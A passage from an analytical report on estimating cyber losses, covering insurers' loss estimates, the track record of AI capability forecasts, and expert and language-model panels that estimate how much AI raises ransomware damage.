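The CrowdStrike ranges were much wider, with CyberCube's upper limit almost four times its lower one. All the ranges include the values between $540 million and $960 million, but the estimates agree less than this overlap suggests. Parametrix counted only the Fortune 500, yet its lower limit was higher than the lower limits for the whole world. The estimates were also not independent, because Guy Carpenter built its own by adapting scenarios from modelling firms' catalogues. None of those scenarios directly matched the outage, so Guy Carpenter's analysts adjusted them for how far the outage had spread and how long it lasted, which made the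 result depend as much on expert judgment as on the models.

It is unclear whether the ranges contained the true figure. A year after the outage, industry sources told Insurance Insider US that the financial effects had been negligible (*The legacy of CrowdStrike's outage, one year on*). That seems to fit the bottom of the ranges better than the top, but even CyberCube's upper limit was only about 10% of a year's cyber insurance premiums, so the sources might have called a loss of that size negligible too.

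The answer also depends heavily on which losses are counted. Fortune reported an estimate that the outage cost Fortune 500 companies $5.4 billion in total, five to ten times Parametrix's estimate of the insured losses.

### Why famous cases cannot show the average error

One large underestimate doesn't show that early loss estimates are usually too low. People study the Change Healthcare attack because it was enormously expensive, and an incident is more likely to become that expensive if its costs exceed early estimates. An incident expected to cost $1 billion that ended up costing $50 million would attract much less attention. A list of famous incidents will therefore contain too many underestimates, even if early estimates are right on average.

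A fair test would compare the first reserve (the amount an insurer sets aside for a claim) with the final payment for every claim the insurer received in a given year. Insurers have these records. The nearest public figures are in the *Report on the Cybersecurity Insurance Market* (2025) from the NAIC, the association of US state insurance regulators. In 2024, insurers closed 28,555 cyber claims without payment and 9,941 with payment.

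So any reserve was too high for about three-quarters of closed claims. Some of these claims were probably precautionary, since many companies notified their insurers after the CrowdStrike outage before they knew whether they had a claim. Still, based on these figures, early estimates could be too high for most incidents and far too low for a few. If so, the average error would depend almost entirely on those few incidents, and measuring it would take thousands of claims.

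### What insurers' results reveal

Insurers estimate losses every time they set a price, and they lose money if the estimates are too low. The usual measure is the loss ratio, the cost of claims as a share of premiums. If an insurer sets prices expecting to pay out 60% of premiums and pays out 90%, it either underestimated its losses or had a bad year.

The NAIC publishes insurers' actual loss ratios but not the ones they expected, so its data alone can't be used to check their estimates. In 2024, the ratios of the twenty largest groups ran from 9% at Beazley to 96% at Starr, with a median of 49%. Luck matters a great deal in any one year, so Beazley's low ratio doesn't show that its underwriters were far too pessimistic. On its $185 million of premiums, each $10 million claim adds about five percentage points. A comparison over ten years would be more informative, provided the insurer still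 had its original expectations on file.

The ratio for the whole market is less affected by luck, but it also changes when prices change. The ratings agency AM Best found that the US ratio rose by 4.3 points to 53.0% in 2025, the first time it had passed 50% since the ransomware surge during the pandemic (Reinsurance News). Prices were also falling. An 8% price cut would have produced the whole increase even if claims had not changed, so the higher ratio is not good evidence that attacks became more costly.

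The 53.0% is itself an early estimate, so a firm that checked its model against the 2025 ratio would be comparing one estimate with another. Loss ratios include reserves for claims that are still open, and about 18% of the claims reported to US insurers in 2024 had not closed. Verizon's *2026 Breach Impact Study* (2026) has the same limitation because its insurance data mix final payments with reserves, and recent claims are more likely to be open. Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Insurance Loss Ratios Rise as Pricing Cuts Erode Premium Growth* (2026) reports that claims are shifting towards lawsuits and other third-party cases, which take longer to settle. Insurance Journal's *US Cyber Insurance Market Sees Flat Premium* (2026) reports signs that insurers will eventually have to raise their reserves.

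### Where commercial models disagree

Insurers also buy models of catastrophes that hit many clients at once. Comparing several models on the same portfolio shows how much loss estimates depend on the choice of model. Guy Carpenter, which works with several, says the models disagree more about moderately large losses that recur every few years than about the most extreme losses.

Models agree less about moderate losses than about extreme ones, which is surprising because there is more experience of moderate losses. One explanation is that modellers have concentrated on the single huge event that could bankrupt an insurer. Guy Carpenter counts five smaller catastrophes between May 2023 and August 2024, including Change Healthcare and CrowdStrike, and says such events are harder to model than the huge one. Several in one year could add more than ten points to the industry's loss ratio, about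 as much as insurers had expected from the huge event alone. The closer agreement about extreme losses is weak evidence that those estimates are accurate, since no event has tested them and the modellers may share assumptions.

CyberCube said the outage could be the largest single loss in about twenty years of cyber insurance, but also rated it as a loss to expect every two to six years. At that rate, there would be three to ten such losses in twenty years. But the market was much smaller for most of that time (US premiums more than doubled between 2020 and 2024 alone), so the same outage in 2010 would have cost insurers far less. There is therefore too little comparable history to refute CyberCube's estimate or to give it much support.

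### Loss distributions inferred from prices

In *The County Fair Cyber Loss Distribution* (2021), Daniel Woods, Tyler Moore and Andrew Simpson inferred insurers' loss estimates from their prices, without seeing their claims. They collected 6,828 prices from documents that 26 insurers had filed with US regulators, and searched for the loss distributions that best explained the prices.

The method works because insurers sell different amounts of cover. Suppose a policy that pays up to $1 million costs $10,000 a year, and one that pays up to $2 million costs $13,500. The extra $3,500 buys cover only for the part of a loss between $1 million and $2 million. If the insurer expects to pay out 60% of its premiums, it expects to pay $2,100 a year for that part, which is 0.21% of the extra $1 million in cover. The insurer therefore puts the chance of a loss above $1 million at 0.21% or more, and the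 chance of one above $2 million at 0.21% or less. Prices for other amounts of cover show more of the insurer's estimated distribution of losses.

For an imaginary retailer with $50 million in revenue, the combined distribution gave a 2.3% annual chance of a liability loss between $100,000 and $10 million. A security team would otherwise get this kind of number from an expert, and this one comes from companies with money at stake.

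It is still an estimate of what insurers believed, not of what incidents cost. The 60% in the example is a guess, and changing it to 40% would cut the inferred probability by a third. Prices also reflect competition, and an insurer may copy a rival's prices. Because policies have upper limits, prices give almost no information about losses above the largest amount of cover on sale, which may account for much of the expected loss.

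## How forecasts about AI have turned out

Nearly all the forecasts about AI that have come due concern capability, such as the score that the best model will reach on a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) by the end of the year. These forecasts have been too low more often than too high. Many capability forecasts can be checked within months. Forecasts of incidents, such as an AI agent breaking into a hospital's network, are harder to check because someone has to notice the break-in and establish that AI caused it. Forecasts of harm also require a count of the deaths or costs.

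### A tournament from 2022

In 2022, 169 people took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which asked about threats such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. Some were experts in these subjects, and others were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. Of the 172 questions, 38 now have answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group assigned to the results AI achieved on four tests.

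| What AI achieved | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its score on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

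If the four results had been independent, the chance of all four happening would have been about 1 in 32,000 based on the superforecasters' estimates and about 1 in 500 based on the experts'. But the same advances in language models raised all the scores, so the four results should be counted as closer to one surprise than four separate ones.

The experts did better on these questions, but they seem to have expected faster change in general, which helped them on AI and hurt them on climate technology. They expected green hydrogen to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts' median forecast for the carbon dioxide that machines would remove from the air that year was 0.60 million tonnes, and the superforecasters' was 0.32 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally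 accurate.

Both groups were far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public. Yet individual forecasters were no more accurate than two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or rare events that did not happen. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. The median may have been slightly more accurate than assuming no change, but it was no more accurate than extending the trend.

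The tournament also asked about catastrophes by 2100. The correlations between people's accuracy on the resolved short-range questions and their estimates of these long-term risks were all close to zero. Thirty-eight questions measure one person's skill only roughly, which would hide a weak relationship. Even a strong correlation would have shown only that more accurate people tend to give higher or lower risk estimates, not that their estimates are right. The next group of questions resolves in 2030.

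### Forecasts one year ahead

AI Digest, a website about AI progress, collected forecasts from 421 people around the start of 2025 about the state of AI at the end of that year. Most of them followed the site. Nearly three-quarters had some professional or academic experience in AI, though usually no more than five years, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the forecasts with the results. Some respondents also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result, and the last column of the table shows how many of those ranges did.

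| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result | Hit rate of 80% ranges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; human experts score 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench (hacking-contest tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
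| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% |
| Americans who call computers or technology the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% |

On the five benchmarks, the median was almost exact twice, too low twice and too high once. Pooled over all seven questions, about 77% of the 80% ranges contained the result. That is remarkably good next to the Canadian intelligence analysts, whose 90% ranges had hit rates of 35% to 50% before training. But fewer than half of the people who answered each question gave a usable range, and they may have been the more careful ones. All the ranges for one question also depend on the same result, so the 77% rests on seven results. (Epoch AI raised the OSWorld result from 66.3% after first publishing its analysis, so that hit rate may refer to the older figure.)

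The accuracy of forecasts for FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, depended heavily on when people made them. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had raised the record from 2% to about 25%. The median forecast made before the announcement was about 30% below the final score. People who forecast afterwards were more accurate but overreacted to the news, and their median was about 10% too high.

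As in the tournament, views about the distant future were not related to accuracy. Respondents who expected machines to outperform people by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later. But a few people with very short timelines did well. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that three of its staff finished 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413. They chose to publish their names, so others who placed lower may have stayed anonymous. The three beat most people on Cybench and did worst on tests of coding or AI research, where they expected too much progress. The 2026 survey, which closed in January, covers benchmarks, revenue, uplift and public opinion, and most of the answers will not be known until the end of the year.

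### Forecasts that progress overtook

The AI Digest respondents followed AI closely and expected it to advance quickly. Panels recruited for broader expertise have made larger errors. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), run by the Forecasting Research Institute, surveys computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy researchers, along with superforecasters and the public. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) included responses from 277 experts.

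In late 2025, the panel forecast the best score on the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. By the time the institute published these forecasts, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already scored 33%. A comment below the article notes that the set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, while each of the four best models before it had solved one. The experts clearly expected too little, but on a test this small, an error of five years is a difference of about three problems.

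Much the same happened in spring 2026 with a measure from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI capabilities. METR estimates the length of the software tasks that a model can complete 80% of the time, with length defined as the time a human expert needs. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports on a survey that opened on 20 April, when the record was 1.5 hours. The median forecasts for the end of the year were 3.4 hours from experts and 3.5 from superforecasters. On 8 May, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, so more than four-fifths of the growth that the median expert expected by December had happened before the survey closed. Superforecasters had previously been more cautious than experts, but they now expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks by 2028, two years earlier than experts did.

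Individual forecasters have had similar trouble this year. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reviews one person's ten predictions as they stood in August. It says one of them, that AI would not play Pokémon or a similarly difficult game as well as a typical ten-year-old, appears to be false. In June, Anthropic's Fable finished a Pokémon game in about 50 hours.

In biology, most experts in one study underestimated what AI could already do. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* asked 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters about several capabilities AI might gain, including matching a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory work. Most of the experts thought these capabilities would probably arrive between 2030 and 2040, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy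 of safeguards*. But the institute and its partner SecureBio found that o3 could already match such a team on the test.

*AIs are expert-level at many virology skills* reports that, on the same test, expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, while o3 scored 43.8%. The expert forecasters were well qualified in biology. The Forecasting Research Institute says that 59% of them had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory work, and most had a doctorate. But the question also required knowledge of AI, and a biologist who had last tried a chatbot a year earlier would have had an outdated idea of what it could do.

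### Cyber capability

The AI Digest forecasters made their largest benchmark error on Cybench, whose tasks come from professional contests in which people find and exploit planted software flaws. The median forecast was 62% and the result was 82%. If the score rose steadily over the year, it passed 62% in July, about five months early. Epoch AI read respondents' few dozen explanations and found two likely mistakes. Some respondents judged the tasks hard without extending the trend in the scores. Others thought that AI companies would avoid publishing high scores, because a model that is good at hacking would attract scrutiny.

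Extending the trend in AI capabilities would sometimes have underestimated progress. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, citing a leap in its hacking ability. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and put the model's ability to exploit software flaws about seven months ahead of trend, but found it unclear how much the model improved the discovery of flaws in practice. A security team that had planned by the trend would therefore have been about seven months late in preparing for the model's ability to exploit flaws, but perhaps not late in preparing for its ability to find them.

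The survey's respondents also forecast OpenAI's own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise from low to medium in 2025, 65% that the rating for acting autonomously would do the same, and 30% that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks would rise from medium to high. All three rose. The Brier score for these forecasts is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% each time, but three questions are far too few to judge the respondents' accuracy. A fourth forecast, about persuasion, can't be scored because OpenAI dropped the category.

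These ratings are a company's judgments about what its models could do, so a medium cybersecurity rating does not mean that anyone has used the model in an attack.

### From capability to practical effects

The effects of AI's abilities have been harder to forecast, and the errors have gone in both directions. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the clearest overestimate, which comes from a randomised trial by METR. Sixteen experienced programmers worked through 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI.

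Before a trial of AI tools for programmers, economists predicted that AI would cut the time per task by 39%, machine-learning experts predicted 38%, and the programmers themselves predicted 24%. Tasks instead took 19% longer with AI. After the trial, the programmers still believed that AI had saved them 20% of their time. Doing a task with AI did not show them how long it would have taken without AI, so they lacked the feedback that makes weather forecasters accurate.

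AI tools have improved enormously since early 2025, so the trial is better evidence about forecasters than about what AI does for programmers today.

The AI companies' revenue, by contrast, was nearly twice the median forecast in the AI Digest survey. This was partly because the survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion used OpenAI revenue numbers from August 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the figure was about $6.4 billion by the end of that year. Many respondents assumed that revenue would double or triple, but even tripling the newer figure gives $19.2 billion, far below the $30.4 billion that the companies reached. The same respondents greatly overestimated how many Americans would come to see technology as the country's main problem. Epoch AI suggests that forecasts of real-world effects were worse partly because there was less good data to extrapolate from, which is also the difficulty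 with forecasting cyber incidents.

### Incidents and harm

Forecasts of incidents and harm from AI have almost no track record. Among the tournaments, surveys and prediction lists discussed here, only one forecast of an AI-related attack has come due, and no forecast of harm from AI has. Forecasting sites or insurers may have others.

The State of AI Report, a yearly review whose writers grade their own predictions, predicted in 2025 that a cyber attack using deepfakes or AI agents would trigger the first emergency debate on AI security at NATO or the United Nations. A year later, the writers graded the prediction "partial". Because it combined an attack with a political reaction, this partial success is weak evidence of anyone's ability to anticipate attacks. The prediction also had no probability attached, so it can't be used to assess calibration.

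The forecasts of harm that include probabilities have not yet been resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that in spring 2026 the median LEAP expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. Superforecasters said 70% and the public 35%. If no such event happens, these forecasts can't be scored until 2050.

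The panel's forecasts of cybercrime should be easier to check, because the FBI publishes a yearly total of reported losses. That total was nearly $21 billion in 2025. For 2026, the median expert expected $25 billion if AI progresses slowly through 2030 and $31 billion if it progresses rapidly. However, nobody will know in 2027 which scenario the world is in, so it will be unclear which forecast to score. If losses keep growing as they have since 2022, the 2026 total will be about $27 billion, between the two forecasts. A total close to that would do little to show whether AI had made cybercrime worse.

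Wording can also leave a forecast unresolved after something very similar has happened. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension did not count because the models had already been released.

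For the most severe harms, waiting will hardly show which risk estimates are accurate. The median expert in the biology study put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI gained certain abilities, including the virology skill that o3 turned out to have. A year without such an epidemic is almost equally likely under either figure (99.7% against 98.5%). It would take 57 such years in a row to halve the odds that the higher figure is right rather than the lower one. The experts misjudged AI's virology skill, but that does not show whether they were right about how much such an AI adds to the risk.

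### Automated forecasters

Language models now compete with the people who make these forecasts. Metaculus, a forecasting website, regularly matches ten professional forecasters against bots that outside developers have built from these models. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals led a team of the ten best bots by an average of 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, 1.25 in spring 2026 and 0.26 in summer 2026.

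The summer result was a statistical tie (p = 0.935), but that p-value implies a standard error of about 3 points, so either team could have had a true lead of about 6 points. In the individual rankings, four of the ten professionals beat every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring.

A team of all 274 bots lost to the professionals by 12 points per question. Pooling forecasts helped people in the 2022 tournament, but this team combined the best bots with many weak ones.

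Bots have also started to win open contests. The Metaculus Cup asks about fifty questions a season, such as who will win an election in Nepal, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. In the spring of 2026, people took the first two places and a bot came third. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) shows a bot in the lead on 20 August, and bots held the top two places when the summer contest ended, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). No bot had won before. Luck plays a large part in who comes first over fifty questions, so the bots' steady rise up the table is better evidence of their skill than the win.

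In July, Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reached a similar conclusion from a separate set of questions. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes this conclusion in *Not So Fast*. It argues that the forecasts of an AI that relies on market prices will move whenever the market does, and describes a question about the US Federal Reserve on which superforecasters kept their forecast unchanged and were right. The company says that language models have not matched superforecasters in its work for clients, though it admits the sample is small. It also cites the professionals' large lead at Metaculus, but that lead had disappeared by 2026.

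Some claims about how well the bots forecast deserve more trust than others. Some researchers test models on questions whose answers are already known, and *AI forecasting in 2026* warns that information about the answers can leak into such tests. The Metaculus contests avoid this problem because nobody knows the answers when the forecasts are due.

Their questions are mostly about public events that resolve within months, but a company considering an AI agent wants to know how much giving the agent access to its systems would change its chance of a costly incident. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists conditional forecasts like this among the things that AI forecasters have yet to prove they can do. Such forecasts are also hard to score, whether people or machines make them, because the company will either grant access or not, and will never see what would have happened otherwise.

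## Expert panels and language models on AI-assisted attacks

Uplift is the increase in a risk factor, such as the number of attackers or their chance of success, from using AI. An insurer that wants to know how much more ransomware to expect as AI improves needs an estimate of uplift. Nobody can observe it directly, because the same criminals can't be observed both with and without AI at the same time. SaferAI, a research organisation, and its co-authors have tried to estimate it with expert panels. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* describes their method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* applies it to cyber attacks.

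### From benchmark tasks to yearly damage

The researchers chose nine scenarios, each with a particular attacker, target and type of attack. In the simplest, an amateur uses deceptive emails to redirect a company's invoice payments. In the most sophisticated, hackers working for a leading state steal weapon designs. For each scenario, the researchers multiplied the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage per success. This method is similar to FAIR, except that it covers every victim in the world instead of one company.

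In the ransomware scenario, groups of about ten criminals attack companies with $10 million to $50 million in revenue. They break in through a software flaw, steal data, encrypt files and demand payment. Without AI, the researchers put the yearly damage at

10 groups × 200 attempts × 6.4% success × $0.8 million = $102 million

The 6.4% comes from dividing an attack into nine steps and multiplying their chances of success. The chances are 60% for getting in, 50% for running the attacker's own code, 70% for gaining administrator rights, 65% for spreading to other machines and 80% for encrypting the files. The other four steps are easier. Each figure is the chance of success if the earlier steps worked. If all nine figures are a tenth too high (55% instead of 50%, for example), the result is 2.4 times what it should be.

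To account for AI, the researchers used hacking-contest tasks from Cybench and a second benchmark, BountyBench, made up of flaws in real software that companies had offered rewards for. They ranked the tasks by difficulty and picked five from each benchmark. For each task, they asked experts to estimate a factor's value if that were the hardest task the attackers' AI could solve. With ten factors and five tasks per factor, each expert had to make 50 estimates per round, each with a range and a confidence level, as in the IDEA protocol.

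The question rests on the assumption that an AI that can solve one task can also solve all the easier ones, which is badly wrong for BountyBench. The researchers ranked its 47 flaws from easiest to hardest, mostly with a language model. The best system in the published results found five of them, ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41. Because these ranks add up to slightly more than the ranks from 1 to 14, the researchers treated the system as able to find the 14 easiest flaws, although it had found only two of those.

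The last step is a Monte Carlo simulation. In each of 100,000 runs, the computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from distributions fitted to that expert's answers, and multiplies the values. The spread of the results shows how unsure the experts are about average yearly damage. It leaves out random variation from year to year, so it isn't a loss exceedance curve.

### How many ransomware groups AI would add

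Estimating even one factor, such as the number of groups, takes a lot of judgment. No register of ransomware groups exists, so the researchers started from LockBit, a criminal business that let other criminals ("affiliates") use its ransomware for a share of the ransom and had 193 affiliates at its peak. They assumed that the three largest such businesses had 150 affiliates each and five others had 50 each, for a total of 700.

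They then estimated that about a third of affiliates would be groups of ten, which they rounded down to 200. Of these, 40% would attack companies of the right size, 40% of those would both steal and encrypt data, and 29% of those would get in through a software flaw. That leaves about nine groups, which they rounded to 10, with a range of 1 to 40.

Other reasonable assumptions give quite different answers. The 40% figure for both stealing and encrypting data comes from one source. Other sources the researchers cite found data theft in 83% to 96% of ransomware cases. Using 90% would give 21 groups, though some of those cases may have involved theft without encryption.

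In the workshop, experts disagreed about whether a lack of technical skill was what kept criminals out. Some argued that the main barrier was being accepted as an affiliate, since the ransomware group LockBit had asked newcomers for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others thought that AI would let newcomers work alone with old, freely available ransomware, but victims might not take an unknown group's threats seriously. Existing groups could also switch to attacking smaller companies, which would raise the number in this scenario without any new criminals joining.

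*Scalable Delphi* reports that the experts' mean estimate in the first round was 22 groups if AI could solve only the easiest of the five BountyBench tasks and 52 if it could solve the hardest. After the discussion, their median for the hardest task was 30, three times the baseline. The mean of 22 is surprising. The best AI system at the time could already solve the easiest task, so this estimate implies that existing AI could more than double the number of groups. With only nine experts on the panel, one or two high answers could account for the high mean.

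### Where the experts disagreed

SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They were a convenience sample, so their average estimate may differ from the profession's. They gave estimates before and after an online discussion led by superforecasters. They covered only the ransomware scenario, because even one scenario takes weeks of part-time work.

The experts disagreed much more about counts and costs than about probabilities, and only their disagreement about counts and costs grew as the tasks the AI could solve got harder. This is partly because probabilities can't exceed 100%. A step that already succeeds 80% of the time can improve by at most a quarter, while the number of attacking groups has no such limit. Similar probability estimates are therefore weaker evidence of shared knowledge than they seem.

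Some answers were probably slips. One expert gave a value one-third of the baseline, and another gave the same number for all five tasks.

The researchers also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were further from the group's average. The correlation varied from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts, with a mean of 0.38. The correlation shows whether experts allow for their colleagues being right, but the colleagues may all be wrong. In Holm and colleagues' surveys, agreement with other experts was only a modest sign of good calibration.

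An earlier pilot, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), asked experts to estimate the chance that a criminal group succeeds at one step, creating malware. The experts started from a baseline of 25% without AI and saw five Cybench tasks of increasing difficulty. They put the chance at 30% to 35% with the AI of the time and at 40% to 65% with AI that could solve the hardest tasks. The pilot also showed that discussion itself can create disagreement.

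The experts worked in two groups, which drew opposite conclusions from the same material. Group A thought many criminals lacked technical skill, so an AI that solved hard tasks would help them a lot. Group B thought contest tasks were too tidy to reveal much about real malware. On the fourth task, the groups' averages were 18 percentage points apart before discussion and 25 points apart afterwards, because group A's members had raised their estimates together. An organisation that had hired only one of these groups would have seen its experts converge and might have trusted the result.

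The published answers to that task come from five of the nine people who attended. Two had left halfway through, and Murray and colleagues excluded two others who had misread the question. Participants had 15 minutes per task and saw the tasks in order of difficulty. Some said this order made them feel they should raise their estimate each time.

### Eight scenarios without a human panel

For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI replaced the panel with a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model simulated five experts, including a malware analyst and a compliance officer, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values.

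On the ransomware scenario, where a comparison was possible, the model's probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average, but its estimates of counts and costs were up to 70% lower. The experts' answers implied a much larger rise in total damage than the model's, in some comparisons more than ten times as large. The model's most likely value for the number of groups was 12 with late-2025 AI and 18 with AI that could solve the hardest task.

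In seven of the nine scenarios, estimated damage was higher with late-2025 AI than without it. However, the researchers had selected scenarios in which they expected AI to help attackers, and the result comes almost entirely from one language model.

Estimated damage fell in the other two scenarios, espionage by a leading state and ransomware against large companies. The model's explanation was that unreliable AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. The researchers found that the drop also came from the model's ranges, which were often narrower and more symmetric than the baseline ranges. Suppose the most likely number of groups is 10 and the possible range is 0 to 60. The PERT distribution used in these models has a mean of (0 + 4 × 10 + 60)/6, or 16.7. With a range of 5 to 20, the mean is 10.8, so expected damage falls by about a third even though the most likely number is still 10.

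*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* advises against using its exact numbers for decisions, but suggests that comparisons between scenarios could help set priorities. The comparisons also need care, because deceptive emails had the largest uplift from late-2025 AI and neither benchmark tests deception. The language model estimated how well an AI would write such emails from how well that AI found software flaws.

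### Testing language models on known answers

In *Scalable Delphi*, Tobias Lorenz and Mario Fritz tested more thoroughly whether language models can stand in for an expert panel. Fritz also co-authored the SaferAI study. Five copies of a model answer as different experts, a sixth summarises their answers, and the five then revise their own answers. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 answered all the ransomware questions this way in about 11 minutes for $11.

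Since nobody knows the true uplift, Lorenz and Fritz tested the panels on benchmark scores. They hid one AI system's score, showed the panel descriptions of all the systems and the scores of the others, and asked it to estimate the missing score. The table compares the panels' errors with the errors from simply averaging the visible scores. CyberGym, the third benchmark, tests whether AI systems can write programs that trigger known flaws in open-source software.

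| Benchmark | Correlation with true scores (GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.1) | Average error in points (GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.1) | Average error of a simple average |
|---|---|---|---|
| BountyBench | 0.97, 0.95 | 5.7, 6.1 | 12.3 |
| Cybench | 0.97, 0.98 | 4.5, 4.9 | 20.0 |
| CyberGym | 0.91, 0.93 | 5.6, 4.9 | 16.7 |

These are good predictions. Across all three benchmarks, GPT-5.1's Brier score was 0.129, compared with 0.163 for always predicting the overall success rate. Its calibration error was only 0.006, and its resolution was 0.040. The models had not simply memorised the scores, since they were off by 13 to 19 points when asked for Cybench scores without seeing any others.

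The BountyBench correlations make estimating the scores look easier than it was. AI systems find few of the flaws but can repair many, so anyone who knows which kind of task a score refers to will get a high correlation. Within each kind of task, the average correlation was 0.71.

The models' ranges were much worse than their best guesses. They contained the true value between 39% and 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark. The models gave lowest and highest plausible values without a confidence level, so Lorenz and Fritz warn against treating the ranges as calibrated. But a risk model needs ranges with a known confidence level, because ranges that are too narrow can make the expected loss far too low, as in the earlier ransomware example.

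Using five personas doesn't solve this problem, because their estimates are mostly similar. On the ransomware questions, different personas of the same model differed by an average of 2.4 points in the first round and 0.5 points after receiving the summary. The same persona on different models differed by 4.8 points in the first round and 4.4 points afterwards. Because one panel's final answers show almost no disagreement, Lorenz and Fritz recommend judging uncertainty by the first-round spread and the disagreement between models.

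The choice of model matters most for counts. The table shows the panels' final medians for an AI that can solve the hardest BountyBench task, multiplied together to give the number of attacks.

| Panel | Groups | Attempts per group | Attacks per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline without AI | 10 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Human experts | 30 | 400 | 12,000 |
| GPT-5.1 | 27 | 310 | about 8,400 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 175 | 900 | 157,500 |

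Claude Opus 4.1's figures imply about 19 times as many attacks as GPT-5.1's. The models' explanations don't help a reader choose between the two sets of figures, because both list the same limits on growth, such as law enforcement and a saturated market, but attach very different numbers to them.

### An ambiguous question about ransoms

The models and the human experts disagreed on the ransom question because they interpreted it differently, not because they held different views about AI. The briefing gave an average payment of $550,000 and a payment rate of 30%, which makes the average over all victims $165,000. The human experts estimated the payment among victims who pay, but four of the five personas on each model started from $165,000.

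SaferAI's model has a separate factor for the chance that a victim pays, so entering $165,000 would count that chance twice and reduce the average ransom to about $50,000 per attack. Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question to specify victims who pay and asked it again. The table shows first-round medians.

| Panel | Easiest task, original wording | Hardest task, original wording | Easiest task, new wording | Hardest task, new wording |
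|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | $180,000 | $220,000 | $575,000 | $700,000 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | $175,000 | $575,000 | $575,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Human experts | $550,000 | $750,000 | not asked | not asked |

The new wording removed most of the gap. Language models have an advantage here because researchers can rerun them after fixing one unclear sentence, whereas reconvening nine experts over it would have been impractical.

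The Delphi procedure made the original error worse. One Claude Opus 4.1 persona understood the question as intended and answered $575,000, then cut its estimate to $275,000 because the summary showed that the others were far lower. The panel's written explanations didn't reveal the misunderstanding. Lorenz and Fritz found it in the models' longer reasoning records, which human experts don't produce.

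They investigated this question because the models' answers differed from the experts'. If the models and the experts had misread a question in the same way, their answers would have matched and nobody would have checked. Fixing only the mismatches raises agreement but makes that agreement weaker evidence that the answers are right.

### What accuracy on benchmarks can show

Lorenz and Fritz treat accuracy on known quantities as a necessary condition, so failing their tests would disqualify an estimator, but one that passes could still give wrong risk estimates. How much passing should count depends on how many bad estimators would also pass. If 95% of estimators that are good at judging uplift would pass, and so would 80% of those that are bad at it, passing would raise the probability that an estimator is good from 50% to only 54%.

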